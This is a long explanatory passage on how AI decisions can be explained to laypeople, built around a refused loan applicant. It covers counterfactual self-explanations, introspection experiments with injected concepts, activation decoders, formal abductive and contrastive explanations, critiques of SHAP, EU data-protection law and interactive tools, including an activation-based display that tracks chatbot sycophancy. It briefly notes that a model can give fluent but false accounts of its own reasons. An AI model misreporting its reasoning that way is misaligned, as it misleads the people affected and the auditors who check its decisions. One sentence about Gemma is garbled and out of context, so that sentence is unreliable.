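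A more direct test is to ask the model for a counterfactual. If the bank's model answers that it would have approved the applicant with a debt of 12,000 euros, someone can change the figure and run the model again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this check, counting a self-explanation as faithful if the proposed edit flips the model's own prediction. It also measures how small the edit is. Without that second measure, a model could score well by proposing extreme changes, such as no debt and a much higher income.

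### Reports about known internal states

The tests so far compare a model's report with its behaviour, but researchers can make a closer comparison if they control what is inside the model. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked how much each feature counted. According to a summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), the models reported the weights accurately. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from common sense.

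This is the most encouraging result for the applicant, who wants to know how much her debt counted compared with her income. Plunkett and colleagues caution that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves instead of observing their own computation. The difference would matter little to her as long as the report was right. The larger problem is that the researchers knew the true weights only because they had chosen them, so a bank could not check its own model's report in the same way.

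Other experiments test for a stronger form of introspection, whether a model can detect its current internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), experimenters added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations. They told the model that they might inject a "thought" this way and asked whether it noticed one. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly connected it with text in capital letters. Models succeeded only sometimes, and the paper warns that details such as the thought feeling "overly intense" may be embellishment.

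Scoring these answers takes care because an injected concept can simply make the model produce related words. A model that wrote about shouting, for example, could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore counted an answer only if it mentioned noticing a thought before or while naming the concept.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the models were noticing something odd rather than detecting the injection itself. In the original design, this would look like introspection, because every trial with an injection was also unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B, which had done well on the original task, often reported these as injected thoughts too. When it could choose between an altered prompt, altered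 activations and no change, its answers were close to chance. Qwen-3-32B also failed, mostly reporting no change.

They found a different weakness in an experiment where models learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own activations. A simple classifier given only the input text's initial representation, before the model processed it, predicted the labels as well as the models did. The models could therefore have succeeded without access to their later activations.

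*Latent Introspection* (2026) offers a partial defence. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation and stopped before the second, so the written transcript was the same with or without the injection. Under some prompts, the model's later answers still carried information about whether a concept had been injected and which one. This result is hard to reconcile with *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which argues that models can detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. *Latent Introspection* points out that prompts also change activations, so a model that confuses a prompt with an injection may have detected a real change and been wrong only about its source.

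Singh and colleagues claim only that these experiments have not established introspection, not that models lack it. They could not run their test on the Claude models from the original study. They would also want evidence that a model represents its own states as states, since a crude detector that triggers whenever activations get too large could pass the same tests.

The dispute over the word matters less to the applicant than the difference between these tasks and her question. The experimenters inject one strong concept and ask the model whether it detects anything. The decision to refuse her came from ordinary activations that represented debt, income and everything else in her application together. A model could be good at detecting an injected concept and still be unable to rank its reasons for an ordinary decision.

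### Decoders that turn activations into sentences

Researchers can train a second model to read the first one's activations, rather than ask the first one for its reasons. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes such a model, called an activation oracle, which answers questions about another model's activations in plain language. The bank could record the activations as its model read the application, pass them to the oracle and ask what the model had inferred about the applicant.

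*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains how the oracle receives the recorded activations. Its prompt names the layer they came from, followed by a row of placeholder tokens and the question. Before the oracle answers, the program rescales the activations to the size the oracle requires and inserts them at the placeholders. The oracle and the model under study are usually the same chat model with different small sets of added weights. Developers train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about hidden instructions and about the words surrounding the recorded activations.

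A natural language autoencoder works without a question. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes it, one language model turns an activation into a text description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training improves both together by reducing the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *V* the model that writes the description and *R* the model that rebuilds the activation. A description that left out most of what the activation contained would give a poor reconstruction.

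This links words to internals in a way that an ordinary self-report does not, but the link is weaker than it looks because the training rewards descriptions that the second model can use, whether or not they are true. *From Correlation to Cause* notes that these descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, and that training does not reduce the rate of such claims. The word "lack" made Gemma write briefly, which showed how a text can influence a model and mislead a person.

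Decoders may still reveal things that a model does not state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers give Qwen3-8B English essays by writers with nine native languages and check whether a decoder's descriptions of the model's activations reveal each writer's native language. They also ask the model directly, in 32 wordings. If the descriptions reveal the language but the model's answers don't, the decoder has found something that the self-report leaves out. Such a decoder would be useful to an applicant who suspected that a model had inferred her nationality from her writing.

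But it would not show her whether her nationality had counted against her, because a model can represent something without using it in a given decision. To find out, the bank would have to alter the part of the activations that represents her nationality, or the words in the application that revealed it, and see whether "refuse" changed to "approve".

### What remains when the conversation ends

An attribution chart is the same for everyone who looks at it, so the applicant can show hers to a lawyer, who can dispute it with the bank. Kim and colleagues consider the objection that a conversation leaves no such object for people to examine together. They reply that the model can write a summary report at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, which people can correct and improve until it is satisfactory.

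Such a report would solve part of the problem. The applicant could check it against what she thought she had understood, and the bank would have a document on file. But the report would still be the model's account of itself. If Hao and colleagues had asked the model for minutes of their conversation about scientists, it could have written that it left Einstein out to make room for others, and everyone present could have agreed to that false explanation.

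The report would also depend on the conversation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can lead a language model to give substantially different answers. An applicant who asked mostly about her debt and a lawyer who asked about her nationality might get two fluent reports on the same refusal, with nothing in either to show which was closer to the truth. A tidy summary also leaves the system's decision paths hidden. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden decision paths undermine audits and accountability in AI systems that plan and act in several steps.

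A language model's explanation of its decision would be more useful if it contained claims that an outsider could test. "Your debt was the main reason" is hard to check. An ombudsman could check "with a debt of 12,000 euros and no other change, this model approves the application" by running the changed application several times, since a language model may not give the same answer each time. The bank would have to keep the exact application, the instructions it gave the model and the version of the model that made the decision, because running the case on a later version would test a different system.

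## Formal explanations with guarantees

A formal explanation makes a claim about every possible application, and a program proves that claim from the model itself, so it holds whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. Rerunning one changed application shows an ombudsman only what the model does with that application.

### One refusal, two kinds of explanation

Suppose another lender's rule is to approve anyone who earns at least 40,000 euros and has never defaulted on a loan. The rule also approves anyone with a guarantor, who promises to repay if the borrower does not. An applicant earns 30,000 euros, has never defaulted and has no guarantor, so the lender refuses her.

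An abductive explanation is a set of her details, with none that are unnecessary, that guarantees the output whatever her other details are. Here it consists of her income and her lack of a guarantor. Neither is enough alone, because the lender would approve someone with her income and a guarantor, or someone with no guarantor who earned 50,000 euros and had never defaulted. Her clean record is not part of the explanation because it only helps people who earn enough.

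A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of details that can alter the output if they change while the rest stay the same. For an applicant refused a loan, her income is one such set and her lack of a guarantor is another. Her clean default record is not, since the lender would still refuse her if she had defaulted.

In symbols, let *v* be her details, *F* the set of all features and *f* the model. Fixing the features in a set *S* is enough if

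for every *x*: *x*_S = *v*_S implies *f*(*x*) = *f*(*v*)

and changing them can alter the output if

for some *x*: *x*_(F∖S) = *v*_(F∖S) and *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*v*)

*Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) matches abductive explanations with the question "Why?" and contrastive ones with "Why not?", two of the question categories Liao and colleagues used. A contrastive explanation identifies what to change, while a counterfactual also specifies by how much. For example, raising this applicant's income to only 35,000 euros would not help.

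### How each kind determines the other

Every abductive explanation must share at least one detail with every contrastive explanation. If they shared none, someone could change the details in the contrastive explanation while keeping those in the abductive one fixed, and the output would change despite the guarantee. The applicant's contrastive explanations are income alone and guarantor alone, so her abductive explanation has to contain both. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes each kind as the "minimal hitting sets" of the other, which are sets that share a detail with every explanation of the other kind and contain no unnecessary details.

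A second applicant has the same income and no guarantor, but he has defaulted before.

| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No default | Income and guarantor | Income; guarantor |
| Past default | Income and guarantor; default and guarantor | Guarantor; income and default |

His case has two abductive explanations, and either would correctly answer "Why?". *ExplAIner* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one case has two abductive explanations of different lengths.

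A decision can have several abductive explanations, which lets a lender choose which reason to give. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than 40,000 euros and everyone of a certain nationality. A low earner of that nationality has two abductive explanations, his income and his nationality. The lender could cite his income, attach a valid proof and never mention the discrimination. His only contrastive explanation is income and nationality together, which would expose the discrimination. More generally, any feature that appears in some abductive explanation also appears in some contrastive one, so an auditor with a full list of either kind can find every feature that mattered.

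### How a solver finds an explanation

A solver is a program that finds values that meet a set of logical conditions, or proves that none exist. Researchers first translate the model into such conditions. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes this translation for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The solver then looks for an input that matches the applicant on the chosen details but gets a different output. If there is none, those details are enough to guarantee the applicant's output.

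To find an abductive explanation, a program can start with all the details fixed and release them one at a time:

| Detail released | Question for the solver | Answer | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default record | Does the lender approve anyone with an income of 30,000 and no guarantor? | No | Leave it out |
| Income | Does it approve anyone without a guarantor? | Yes, someone who earns 50,000 and has never defaulted | Keep it |
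| Guarantor | Does it approve anyone with an income of 30,000? | Yes, someone with a guarantor | Keep it |

For the second applicant, the order of release determines which of his two explanations is produced. In the terminology of *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), the result is always "minimal", meaning that it contains nothing superfluous, but it may not be "minimum", meaning the shortest explanation available.

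The procedure takes a lot of computation for neural networks. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, a leading method, needs one query for each input feature, and an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels. Each query can also be very slow. Many networks are built from units that either output zero or pass their input on unchanged. Twenty such units have about a million combinations of states, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰. Solvers can usually rule out many combinations together, but in the worst case solving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

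Releasing many features at once would save queries, but testing each feature separately cannot show that releasing them together is safe. The second applicant is still refused if the program releases only his income or only his default. If it releases both, the refusal is no longer guaranteed, because the lender's rule approves a high earner with a clean record. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore calculate a limit on the combined effect of all the released features. This limit may overestimate the effect, so the explanation may keep pixels it does not need, but the guarantee still holds.

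Questions such as "Why P but not Q?" can be harder still. *Why this and not that?* (2025) formalises them and finds that most of the resulting problems are complete for a complexity class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. The auditor's full list can also be infeasible to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), even counting the abductive explanations of each size is intractable for almost any interesting type of classifier.

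### Which models are small enough

Létoffé and colleagues survey methods that quickly find a single explanation for several types of model, including decision trees, linear classifiers and models whose output never falls as a feature rises. Finding one is hard for random forests and neural networks, and also for decision lists, which are sequences of if-then rules that a layperson can read. A rule applies only if no earlier rule did, so its conditions may not be enough to determine the output. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) shows that people can read an abductive explanation directly from a rule if no other rule conflicts with it and none of its conditions is redundant.

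*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports how long its method takes. The table shows the average times for images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels.

| Units in the network | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 10% of the brightness range | 71 | 21 seconds |
| 100 | 20% | 83 | 48 seconds |
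| About 25,000 | 25% | 248 | 45 minutes |
| About 230,000 | 25% | 452 | 4 hours |

The guarantees here are weaker than the lender's. They cover only limited changes to the remaining pixels, so a larger change might still turn a 7 into a 1. For the two larger networks, the solver also timed out on every pixel it kept. Fixing all 452 pixels guarantees the answer within those limits, but nobody knows whether any one of them is necessary. A revised definition separates pixels the solver has shown to matter from those it could not decide. For the largest network, it gave 207 pixels shown to matter and 249 undecided in 74 minutes, averaged over only three images.

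Boumazouza and colleagues find explanations much faster by accepting approximate bounds. For one traffic-sign network, their method found an explanation of 322 pixels in 7 seconds, while an exact method took 185 seconds to find one of 338. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a small ResNet, a deeper type of image network. But most people still could not use a list of 322 pixels to predict the network's next answer.

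### Why the guarantees do not reach large language models

The networks in these experiments are tiny compared with a large language model, which has billions of weights. Text also has an enormous number of possible inputs. If a model can read any of 50,000 tokens at each position, letting three tokens in a loan application vary produces 125 trillion versions, most of them gibberish. A formal explanation would have to cover all of them, unless researchers could define which changes count as realistic.

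Exact solvers work best on networks made of straight-line pieces, but language models also use exponentials to calculate how much weight to give each word. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes methods for verifying language models as urgently needed and explores simpler mathematical machines, called automata, as a way to help.

A bank could weaken the guarantee instead. Létoffé and colleagues describe explanations that need to hold only for a chosen sample of inputs and that a program can check quickly for any model. The bank could run its language model on 10,000 altered applications and state that the model had approved none with a low income and no guarantor. This would be useful evidence, but the next application could be an exception. The bank could also prove a guarantee for a simpler model trained to imitate the original, but Boumazouza and colleagues warn that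 it may not hold for the original.

### The dispute with SHAP

An abductive explanation concerns what is enough to fix an output, whereas SHAP divides up the difference between an output and an average. The two can disagree even about the lender's rule. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and suppose that half of all applicants earn enough, half have clean records and half have guarantors, independently of one another. The base is then 0.63, and the first applicant's shares are these:

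| Detail | SHAP share | Corrected score | In her abductive explanation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | −0.29 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Default record | +0.08 | 0 | No |
| Guarantor | −0.42 | 0.5 | Yes |

SHAP gives her clean record a nonzero score, although the record made no difference to her refusal. This is consistent with how SHAP defines scores, since clean records do raise approval rates on average. It would mislead her only if she took the scores as a guide to what decided her case.

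The ranking can also be the wrong way round. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second is 1 and −0.5 if the second is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone determines the output, so changing the second has no effect.

SHAP nevertheless gives the first feature a share of zero. The average output is 0.75. If the first feature is added first, it raises the average to 1, a change of +0.25. If the second is added first, it raises the average to 1.25, and the first then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25 that cancels the +0.25. The second feature adds 0.5 in one order and 0 in the other, so its share is 0.25. That share comes entirely from cases in which the first feature is 0, but it is not 0 in this input.

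One reply is that the critics built these models to make SHAP fail. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) acknowledge that they chose some of the outputs to force the scores of influential features to zero. They have also found the same problem in models whose outputs change smoothly, so it does not depend on sudden jumps. Such examples prove that SHAP can mislead, but not that it often does.

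Létoffé and colleagues therefore compared rankings on real data. Their corrected score keeps the Shapley calculation but gives a set of features the value 1 if it is enough to fix the output and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same order), average agreement with SHAP's top five features ranged from 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for handwritten digits. The researchers concluded that there is essentially no correlation, but this overlooks the datasets with high agreement. The corrected scores in this test also came from samples, without a guarantee for all inputs, and disagreement alone does not show which ranking would serve a person better. Corrected scores are never negative, so the applicant could not tell from them whether her income had counted for or against her.

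### Whether laypeople understand them

The applicant could easily misread even a two-item abductive explanation. If she were told that the lender refused her because of her income and her lack of a guarantor, she might conclude that she had to change both, when changing either would be enough. The contrastive explanations would correct this. She might also take a proof that the lender refuses everyone like her as proof that it is right to do so.

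The closest evidence from users is on explanations of the same form but without proofs. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) compared attributions with sufficient conditions, which state what is enough for a prediction, and with counterfactuals. Participants saw an image model's prediction with an explanation, then had to predict the model's behaviour themselves. Their precision, or how often their predictions were right, was 8.1 per cent higher with sufficient conditions than with attributions, and 14.2 per cent higher with counterfactuals. This suggests that these forms of explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour. It leaves open whether a guarantee helps them further, and whether they could cope with an explanation of hundreds of features.

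### What the law asks for

A correct explanation may also fall short of a person's legal rights. An Austrian customer could not get a 10-euro phone contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated him. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how.

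A bare formula is not concise and intelligible enough to meet the Court of Justice's standard, and a solver's proof about a large network would presumably fail for the same reason. The court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A contrastive explanation comes close to this, especially if it includes values: "We would have approved you with an income of 40,000 euros or with a guarantor." The court does not require proof that such a statement is true.

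Proofs may be more useful to the people who check such statements. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An authority with access to the model could use a solver to check that the lender's statement holds for every possible applicant, without publishing the model.

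### From proofs to arguments

An applicant may still want to object to an explanation that has been proved correct. Mathur and Desai call a faithful explanation "conversationally inert" if it can neither adapt to the user nor invite a follow-up. Formal argumentation offers a way for the system to respond to objections. It represents claims as arguments, records which ones attack or support which others, and calculates which claims remain acceptable.

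Suppose the lender claims that an income of 30,000 euros is enough for a refusal. The applicant objects that someone with that income might have a guarantor. The solver confirms that the lender would approve such a person, so the lender has to narrow its claim to people without a guarantor. The applicant then objects that her clean record should count, but the solver finds that the lender would refuse anyone with her income and no guarantor, whatever their record. The remaining claim, that her income and lack of a guarantor are enough for a refusal, is the abductive explanation, and she has seen why it leaves out her record. In a debate between two AI systems, a false claim can go unchallenged because the opponent misses the flaw. A solver that finishes its search will find a counterexample if one exists, but a complete search is feasible only for sufficiently small models.

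Arguments do not need to be backed by proofs, and many systems use them without any. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), learning agents debate an image model's output, using features from inside the model as arguments for and against it. People may have no words for those features, so even a well-structured debate about them could be hard to follow.

In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) asked eight doctors to assess explanations of a model that diagnoses the cause of blackouts. The explanations used ordinary medical terms. The researchers used sentence templates to turn the output of standard explanation methods into arguments that either supported the diagnosis or ruled out alternatives, as doctors do. The arguments for a diagnosis cited the two features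 that an attribution method had ranked highest. If medical experts had not listed one of them as relevant to that diagnosis, the researchers replaced it with a lower-ranked feature that was on the list. This made the arguments sound more medically sensible, but it could hide cases in which the model had relied on something a doctor would reject.

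## Interactive tools for testing a system oneself

Interactive tools let people run a model themselves, so an applicant who doubts an argument about the model does not have to rely on that argument. She can predict a score, change one of her details, see what the model returns and revise her idea of how it works.

### Four moves of a slider

Suppose the first bank gives the applicant it refused a panel that shows her score above a slider for each of her details. She owes 20,000 euros and scored 0.35, but she needs 0.50.

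| Change from her real application | She predicts | The model returns | She concludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt of 16,000 | 0.42 | 0.35 | Repaying a little does nothing |
| Debt of 12,000 | 0.35 | 0.51 | There is a threshold in between |
| Debt of 14,000 | 0.51 | 0.40 | Below the threshold, the score climbs gradually |
| 300 euros more income a month | 0.40 | 0.35 | More income does not help |

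From a counterfactual, she would have learned that a debt of 12,000 euros was low enough. By moving the sliders, she also learns that her first repayments don't help but later ones do.

Her last conclusion is false. She tried the extra income only with a debt of 20,000 euros. With a debt of 14,000, the same extra income would raise her score from 0.40 to 0.50 and get her the loan. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. She cannot find it by moving one slider at a time from the same starting point.

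She also doesn't know how the model behaves at settings she hasn't tried. For instance, it might give lower scores to people with no debt because its training data included few of them. Three sliders with 20 positions each allow 8,000 combinations, and she has tested four. A solver could check them all, but only if the model is small enough.

### Panels and curves

Google's What-If Tool is a well-known panel of this kind. According to *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), it works with any model and lets people explore which features matter for one case or for the model as a whole. But *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that connecting it to a model takes programming skills, so a layperson would need someone else to set it up. Google's Language Interpretability Tool is a similar tool for models that process text. The user edits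 a sentence and compares the model's outputs before and after.

Developers built these tools mainly for specialists, but laypeople want to ask similar questions. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) reports interviews with ten people who had used online services such as credit card approval. The interviewees wanted to know how to improve a decision and how their case compared with similar ones. The researchers recognised both needs from earlier work on experts.

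Another approach is to build a model simple enough to draw in full. A generalised additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = base + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(credit history)

The applicant could read her three values off the curves, add them to the base and get her exact score. Unlike an ICE curve, which describes one person, these curves apply to everyone and together make up the whole model. But a plain additive model has no interactions, so a raise would add the same amount to her score whatever she owed. If the effect of income on repayment depends on debt, the bank would have to accept a less accurate model or add a chart for that pair of features.

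### Whether interactivity helps laypeople

Cheng, Wang and colleagues ran an early test in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019). They had 199 people study an algorithm that sorted university applicants into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept. Some people could change an applicant's 15 attributes and see the resulting decision, while others browsed fixed examples. Half of each group also saw a bar showing how the weighted attributes added up. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

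The quiz had 12 questions, such as which of three applicants the algorithm would rate highest. Some questions were about attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that people could not answer from a general belief that good grades help. The averages below follow from the paper's regression results.

| Version | Correct answers out of 12 | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 min |
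| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 min |
| Fixed examples with the bar | 6.0 | 7.5 min |
| Adjustable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 min |
| Adjustable inputs with the bar | 7.5 | 11.9 min |

The paper reports that people who used interactive versions answered about two more questions correctly than those who used static ones, but took 4.75 minutes longer. Its regression seems to have included the control group among the static versions, which inflates both figures. Without the control group, the differences were 1.5 to 1.8 questions and a little over four minutes. The gain in correct answers is still clear, and it did not depend on people's education or technical literacy. Trust did not differ between the groups. One participant found the algorithm reliable but remained uneasy about a machine making the final decision.

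Some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the sliders. According to the paper, people used the interfaces to answer the quiz. If the tool stayed open, those with adjustable inputs could have entered some of the test cases and read the answers. The algorithm was also linear, so no attribute's weight depended on the others. This is the easiest kind of model to learn one slider at a time, and the result may not carry over to models like the bank's, in which attributes interact.

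Newer studies are smaller and mostly record what people thought of the tools. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) gave 24 people fixed and interactive explanations of a model that identifies birds. In one version, they could change a bird's wing from red to blue and see whether the prediction changed. Participants felt that editing helped them explore the model but sometimes found the interaction confusing.

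Ngai, Bradbury and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, watched 15 people use a panel that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes. Participants imagined themselves as a sample patient and changed the patient's age, weight and smoking status. They often understood the panel better than they had thought, the opposite of the illusion of explanatory depth. Unclear terms and unexplained inputs still held them back. The researchers recruited classmates, lab-mates and relatives. They had no comparison group, so the study cannot show that changing the inputs helped.

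The diabetes panel can also mislead users in a way that the loan panel largely avoids. The bank's model makes the loan decision, so the applicant will be approved with a debt of 12,000 euros if the bank keeps that model. A patient who lowers the weight slider sees the model's prediction for a lighter person with otherwise identical data. The panel cannot show whether losing weight would reduce her own risk by that amount, which is a medical question.

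Understanding a model better does not necessarily lead to better decisions. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) uses this distinction to separate its aims from those of Cheng and colleagues. In the loan trial by He and colleagues, people who could rerun the model with changed values followed wrong advice more often than people without explanations.

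### Watching a chatbot's traits change

Sliders suit a model with a few named inputs, but a chatbot's input is the whole conversation, and its manner can drift as the conversation goes on. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built a display that tracks this drift from the model's activations, described in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026; first released as *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*). An earlier display, *Neural Transparency* (2025), showed people designing a chatbot a fixed picture of its predicted traits.

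The new display covers empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, roboticness and sophistication in Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. For each trait, another language model wrote 40 questions and five pairs of opposite instructions, such as to respond with compassion or with detachment. Llama answered every question under every instruction, which gave 400 replies per trait. After discarding replies that didn't show the intended trait, the researchers averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other to get the trait's direction.

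To score a conversation, the program takes the activations at the last token of the user's message, just before the model starts to reply, and calculates

*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

where *a* is the activations and *v* the direction. Imagine only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in empathetic replies and (1, 1) in unempathetic ones. The direction is (2, 0), and a message that produces activations of (1, 5) scores 2/4, or 0.5. The program then rescales the scores so that every trait runs from −1 to 1.

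The user sees a circular chart beside the chat, with a wedge for each end of each trait. The wedges grow or shrink after every message. Green wedges represent desirable traits such as respectfulness, red ones potentially harmful traits such as sycophancy, and grey ones matters of style. A panel below plots one trait turn by turn, and clicking on a turn shows the message that caused the change. A notice in the chat shows which trait has just moved most.

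### Whether people foresaw the drift

The trial had 246 participants. Each read a chatbot's instructions, rated how strongly it would show the six traits, chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again. Everyone first did this without a display. In a second session with a different chatbot, 81 people again had no display, 85 saw a fixed chart based on the instructions alone, and 80 had the full display. One chatbot was an ordinary assistant and the other was a bold character willing to play any role. Karny and colleagues measured how far people's ratings were from the display's scores.

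People with either display gave ratings closer to the scores than people without one. For the ratings before the chat, the effect size means a random display user would come closer than a random non-user about 64 per cent of the time. But display users made these ratings with the chart in view, and the researchers compared the ratings with the scores on that same chart. The researchers treat this result mainly as a check that people could read the display. The trial does not show whether people foresaw the chatbot's drift, because nobody had to predict how it would change later.

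The main result compares people's ratings after the chat with the chatbot's average scores over the conversation. A random person with the display would rate the chatbot more accurately than a random person without it about 60 per cent of the time, and most of the benefit came with the role-playing chatbot. The full display also did better than the fixed chart by a similar margin (p = 0.037). It had no significant advantage over the fixed chart when the researchers compared ratings with the chatbot's final scores, although someone who had followed the drift should know where it ended. The researchers' explanation is that the question was about the whole conversation, but the instruction only asked people to rate each trait now that they had observed the conversation.

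The display may also have limited overconfidence. People without it rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end than at the start, while display users' ratings did not rise.

### What the display assumes

The researchers calculated every accuracy figure in the trial by treating the display's scores as correct. One participant with the full display ignored it because they could tell whether the replies were honest or toxic by reading them. The participant found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The display's empathy score had been negative on every turn, so the researchers counted this rating as a large error, although they also describe the replies as supportive on the surface. If the direction for empathy was wrong, or had stopped measuring empathy, the participant was right and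 the display was misleading.

Karny and colleagues argue that users could not have copied the answer from the display, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But users who had watched the scores change could roughly average them without learning anything about the chatbot's replies.

The researchers checked the directions by having a language model write instructions that asked for each trait at ten levels. The scores followed the levels closely, with at least 90 per cent of the variation explained. This shows that the scores track what the model has been told to do, not necessarily what it then writes. In simulated conversations, messages designed to draw out a trait also moved its score in the right direction, though by very different amounts. With the assistant, empathy rose by 0.66 and sycophancy by only 0.06. A user might therefore see little change in sycophancy, the trait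 she most needs to know about.

Some evidence supports the display. One participant saw only the fixed chart, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The hidden scores had averaged −0.51 over the last nine turns, so the activations were consistent with the participant's impression of the text.

A direction may also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed conversations in which a chatbot claimed to be conscious or described the spiritual power of chakras. For questions on those topics, the direction flipped, so true answers scored as false. It stayed roughly the same for general science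 questions, so a check on unrelated questions would have missed the flip. The effect was strongest in the largest model and almost absent in the smallest.

Lampinen and colleagues did not test personality traits or Llama, so their finding is a reason for caution about the trait display, not evidence against it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes even a stable direction as a summary of how a model represents a trait, not a complete account of the mechanism. Researchers could test whether the display helps by asking independent readers to rate the chatbots' replies and comparing participants' ratings with theirs.

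### A chat window in front of the tools

Laypeople may not know which of these tools to open or how to read it. KnowThyself, Prasai and colleagues' chat interface, lets people ask in ordinary language to see how a language model works. A language model first rewrites the question. A router then turns the question and each tool's description into lists of numbers and picks the tool whose list is closest to the question's. The model that rewrote the question explains the tool's result next to an interactive chart.

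The four tools cover attention (how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes another), activations, published research and bias. In one example, a user asks how the model attends to other words when it processes "she". The user has not supplied a sentence, so the system makes one up about Maria going to the library, runs the model on it and displays the attention map. When the user then asks about gender bias, the system identifies this as a new task, runs the model on a set of test prompts and scores the answers.

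Prasai and colleagues built the system for practitioners and report no user study. Its conversational interface removes the need to write code, but it could still mislead a layperson. An applicant who asked whether her nationality had affected her refusal might get a chart about a made-up sentence, with a fluent explanation, and not realise that neither was based on her own application.

### How words and views check each other

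Combining chat and a dashboard in one tool, as some interviewees wanted, means each can make up for a weakness of the other. Suppose the applicant types, "What income would get me approved if I can't repay anything?" She need not know that this calls for a search with her debt held fixed. The system opens a panel with the debt slider locked and writes that no income within the slider's range would be enough. She can check this by dragging the income slider from end to end and watching the score. If the language model has misread the result, the panel will not match its answer. The Explanation Navigator also uses words to point out what a chart cannot show.

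This check works only if the panel gets its numbers directly from the credit model and answers the question she asked. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (Gathani, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested such panels written by language models. Depending on the language model, 17 to 45 per cent of the panels did not work. Those that worked could still be set up for the wrong goal (in up to 77.5 per cent of the relevant cases) or fail to apply a restriction (up to 58.2 per cent). They looked plausible and responded to the controls, and the researchers found the errors only by reading the code. If the applicant's panel lowered her debt as her income rose without showing this, it could seem to confirm a false statement.

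Their remedy is to have the language model first write a short specification of the question, from which a program then builds the panel. The specification names the goal, the inputs that may change and any restrictions, so an error can be traced to one place. When the researchers checked the specifications against questions whose meaning they had already written down, about 52 per cent were correct at first, and 80 per cent after repairs aimed at known types of error. Nobody has tested whether laypeople would catch the remaining errors, but a bank could put the specification above the sliders in plain words: "Goal: a score of at least 0.50. You can change: income. Fixed: debt, credit history." The applicant could compare that with what she asked without knowing anything about the model.
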